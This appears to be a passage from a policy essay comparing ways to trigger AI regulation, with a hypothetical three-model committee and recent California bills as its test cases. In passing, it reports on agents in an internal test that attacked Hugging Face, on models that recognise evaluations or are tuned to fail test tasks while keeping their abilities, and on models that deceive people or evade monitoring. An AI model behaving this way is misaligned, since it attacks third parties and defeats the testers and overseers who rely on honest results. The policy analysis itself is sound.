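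Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could instead count spending on compute alone. Either way, they expect the threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

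Composed systems, whose abilities depend partly on the scaffold, are central to Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. They ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the developer could create a serious risk by connecting them.

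Under an entity-based law, no one has to decide what counts as a new model. Under a law about models, someone must decide whether a fine-tuned version, a new scaffold or a combination of existing models is new enough to need its own report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. The company would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

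This also avoids some awkward questions about compute. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a developer uses a covered model to find a better design, then trains a new model of that design with little compute, should the new model be covered because of its origin? A legislature can answer such questions, but developers will look for answers that keep them below the threshold. Some dangers, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, don't come from a model's properties.

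Companies might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot here because few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If that happens, they think entity-based rules would still be needed but would no longer be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They do suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

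The integrator of the three-model committee may spend only a few million dollars a year, which would put it below the spending threshold. Even a very large integrator might not be covered, because the sample statute counts only spending on developing or training advanced models, and joining finished models together is neither. A legislature could also count what companies spend on running models, but then a bank with a large enough AI bill would be regulated as a frontier developer.

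If OpenAI or Google assembled the same committee, the company's duties would cover it however small the components were. An entity-based law therefore deals well with composed systems built inside large AI companies, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but badly with those built by the companies' customers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the SB 53 implementation decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

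### Testing the whole system

A capability threshold depends on what a model or system can do in tests. For example, a legislature could attach duties to any system that can break into a well-defended network without help. Such a threshold measures something much closer to the danger than compute does. Better algorithms don't make it obsolete, and it treats a single model and a system of many models alike if they can do the same things. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and for governments to evaluate advanced models.

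Good tests are expensive. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the current practice as giving models tasks that take experts hours and repeating them many times. Repetition matters because a rare success may be enough for an attacker. A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If each attempt costs $200, testing a single task costs $60,000.

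That might be affordable for the three-model committee, but a router or planner is harder to test. The system described earlier, which can call any one to five of ten models, has 637 possible combinations, and testing all of them on one task would cost about $38 million at the same price. In practice, a tester would let the system choose its own components and also try a few combinations that looked especially dangerous, but might miss the worst one.

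The results also depend on the scaffold. In the experiments on parallel teams, single agents averaged 3.75 out of 16 on the browser exploit and teams of ten copies averaged 5.40. A capability threshold of 5 points would therefore cover the model only when it works in a team. ARC Evals (2024), the group now called METR, warned that it is hard to set an upper limit on what a model can do with clever prompting and tools. It also said that a developer might adjust a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Testers can reduce both problems by trying hard to bring out a model's best performance, but this makes testing more expensive.

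The tests may become less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to get better at recognising when someone is evaluating or training them.

The hardest problem for a capability trigger is deciding whom to test. A law that covers systems with a dangerous ability can't be applied until someone tests for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this gives developers a reason not to look, or not to publish what they find. They also think the most worrying tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Requiring tests from everyone would burden thousands of harmless companies, and a legislature that exempted some would need another trigger to decide which.

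This is why Heim and Koessler proposed training compute as a filter for deciding which models to test. For composed systems, a legislature could use something it can observe without a test, such as the number of users or whether the system can spend money or run code. That filter would cover an integrator that sold the three-model committee to thousands of businesses, but not a criminal group that assembled the same committee in private.

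A law could use capability thresholds more modestly, to set the duties of the companies it covers. The California Assembly analysis describes amendments that would have required developers to name capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document what they did about it. Coverage would still have depended on compute and revenue, with test results determining what a covered company had to do next.

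### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure between compute and capability: pretraining loss, a raw model's error in predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by this figure and base shared safety standards on it. (Perplexity is the same measure in another form, the number e raised to the power of the loss.)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a certain limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities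 at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.90. If these losses use natural logarithms, a model at 0.90 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%, and a model at 0.69 gives it about 50%. OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with the losses of around 1.8 from the DeepMind formula, because DeepMind used different text.

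Loss is an attractive measure because it improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute. If someone finds a way to train a better model with less compute, the model can escape a compute threshold but not a limit on loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. A limit on loss would also apply as readily to an efficient model from a small company as to an expensive one from OpenAI.

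Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone would be a poor limit. The main reason is that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
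|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That makes loss a bad filter, because a filter has to establish that the models it lets through can't do much harm.

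Developers could also make the loss worse on purpose. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks they could do this at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, because it gives the correct token zero probability, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but a developer might find subtler ones, or have legitimate reasons to train a model on something other than predicting the next token.

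Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models learning to act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

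While the limit held, companies would accumulate improvements they couldn't fully use, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the limit later rose, or one company broke it, progress could jump toward where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that further training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome the limit, because even a temporary delay is useful and developers could add other limits later.

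Comparing the loss of different companies' models is difficult but probably possible. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. The models would also have to predict the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily prepare a shared test set.

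None of this gives a figure for the three-model committee. Each model has its own pretraining loss, which doesn't change when the models are combined. Software could average their predictions for each token and calculate the loss of the average, at least if the models split text into tokens in the same way. But the committee's members write complete answers and the software counts votes, so the committee's accuracy depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, which their losses don't determine.

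Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the measurements. The first two measures could also apply to a committee of models, which can be given the same tests as a single model. They would have most of the drawbacks of capability tests, but deciding whom to test is easier because the proposal is for a handful of large companies.

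### Rules on running systems

A composed system does harm only when someone runs it, so a rule could use features of the running system, regardless of how its models were trained. An inspector can count the agents, list the tools and accounts they can reach, and check how much they can do before a person has to approve. Legislators could require logs and live monitoring, limit agents' autonomy, or put duties on the integrator and on the deployer, the business that uses the system.

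An autonomy limit could require a person to approve any payment above $50,000 by the bank's payment committee. If the committee handles 5,000 invoices a day and 2% are that large, staff would have to check 100 a day. The forged $900,000 invoice would have been one of them. A forger who knew the rule could split the $900,000 into 19 invoices of less than $50,000 each, so the bank would also need a limit on the total paid to one supplier. Neither limit requires anyone to decide which of the three models was at fault.

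State legislators already seem to prefer rules about use. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted about a dozen bills on AI safety but 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's AI law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision broadly enough to include small steps toward a final decision. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted businesses that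 the federal government defines as small, but its requirements might have deterred even large users from adopting AI.

They also doubt that deployers can deal with the worst dangers. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a company that buys access to it can rarely detect this, and may itself be deceived. The integrator of the three-model committee can limit what the committee does with a bad answer but can't look inside the models.

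A rule for deployers would also miss what happens inside an AI company before it sells anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, so the rule would have to cover a developer's own use of its models to reach them. It would also work only if people acted on the monitoring. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

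Rules about autonomy are still the most natural way to cover the committee, because they apply to the integrator and to what it built. They can also be narrow. A duty that applies only when a system can move money, change other people's data or start more agents would exempt the contract-reading committee and cover the bank's. Someone running downloaded models on private hardware could ignore this duty, as they could most others. In that case, limits at the receiving end, such as a bank's checks on unusual payments, are more useful than limits on the AI.

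### How the new bills combine these measures

California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. They include a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Two of the bills, AB 1 and SB 27, combine most of the measures described above.

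AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold for models to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of both bills. The strongest duties would apply to large frontier developers. A summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defines these as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

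Changing the measure from revenue to research spending especially affects young companies. A start-up with no revenue has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but it would have the heavier ones once its research budget passed $100 million. A start-up that spent $14 million on a single run of just over 10^25 operations, and little on other research, would be a frontier developer but not a large one. That answers part of Sacks's objection, though such a company currently has no duties under SB 53.

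AB 1 would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a frontier model internally and before they release it. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside the large companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical incident would expand to include incidents like those of the past summer. Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

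Compute and spending would decide whom AB 1 covers, and most of the new duties concern testing and running the models. These duties would not affect the three-model committee, because every component is below the 10^25 threshold. If one component were above it, the state could probably order its developer to suspend it, which would stop the committee indirectly. The integrator would still have no duty to test the combination.

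SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow down the largest companies. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its trigger combines spending and compute. It applies to very large frontier developers, defined as those that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues favour the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also give the most detailed criticism of it.

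From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that such a company could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running agents. After it finished changing a frontier model's weights, the company would also have to wait before using the model to automate AI research. The bill leaves the cap and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

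SB 27's cap on research compute is unusual because it includes the compute used to run agents. Most laws based on training compute treat one agent and a thousand copies of it alike, but under SB 27 the thousand copies would count a thousand times as much toward the company's cap.

The cap and the waiting period apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies will do their research with smaller models. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough that a new model just below 10^25 FLOP could be better than the older, larger models still available under a waiting period of several months. A company could also run many copies of the smaller model as a team. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

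The spending test has a similar weakness, because only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion. A company that spent $1.5 billion on research, $600 million of it on smaller models, would fall below the threshold because only $900 million would count. Start-ups could also do AI research with a large developer's models without a waiting period or any use of the developer's allowance, and the results might reach the developer.

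Newsweek reports that SB 27 would require monthly reports on how companies divide their compute among research, risk mitigation and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues note that no one would independently verify those reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, each company could choose the method of counting operations that made its research share look smallest. A company with many kinds of chips would have more room to do this than one with a few.

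A bipartisan discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act, not yet formally introduced, would override for three years after enactment any state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek, it could conflict with some of the California proposals. Read narrowly, the draft would still let states regulate how businesses combine and run finished models, so it could push states toward the rules that best suit composed systems. But a court might treat a requirement that integrators test their models as a regulation of model development.

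*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a more drastic federal bill from September 2026, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would in effect prohibit systems above a capability threshold. To enforce it, the department would need a test for superintelligence and would have to decide whether to test only single models or also large groups of agents working together.

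The table applies the five options to three cases. The committee consists of three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and its integrator spends $3 million a year on research. The frontier model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and comes from a company that spends several billion dollars. The small firm spends $30 million and has trained an unusually capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Option | Three-model committee | Single frontier model | Small firm's efficient model |
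|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Not covered, because every component is below the threshold | Covered | Not covered, however capable it is |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Not covered, unless a large AI company assembles it | Covered, along with the company's other models and systems | Not covered |
| Capability test of the whole system | Covered if someone tests the combination and it reaches the cut-off | Covered if it reaches the cut-off, which may depend on the scaffold | Covered if it reaches the cut-off, but the law needs a reason to test it |
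| Limit on pretraining loss | No figure for the combination, only one for each component | Covered if its loss is low enough, but later reinforcement learning doesn't count | Covered if its loss is low enough, regardless of compute |
| Rules on running systems | Covered, with duties on the integrator and deployer | Covered when anyone runs it, including its developer if the rule extends to internal use | Covered in ordinary business use, but hard to enforce if people can download it |
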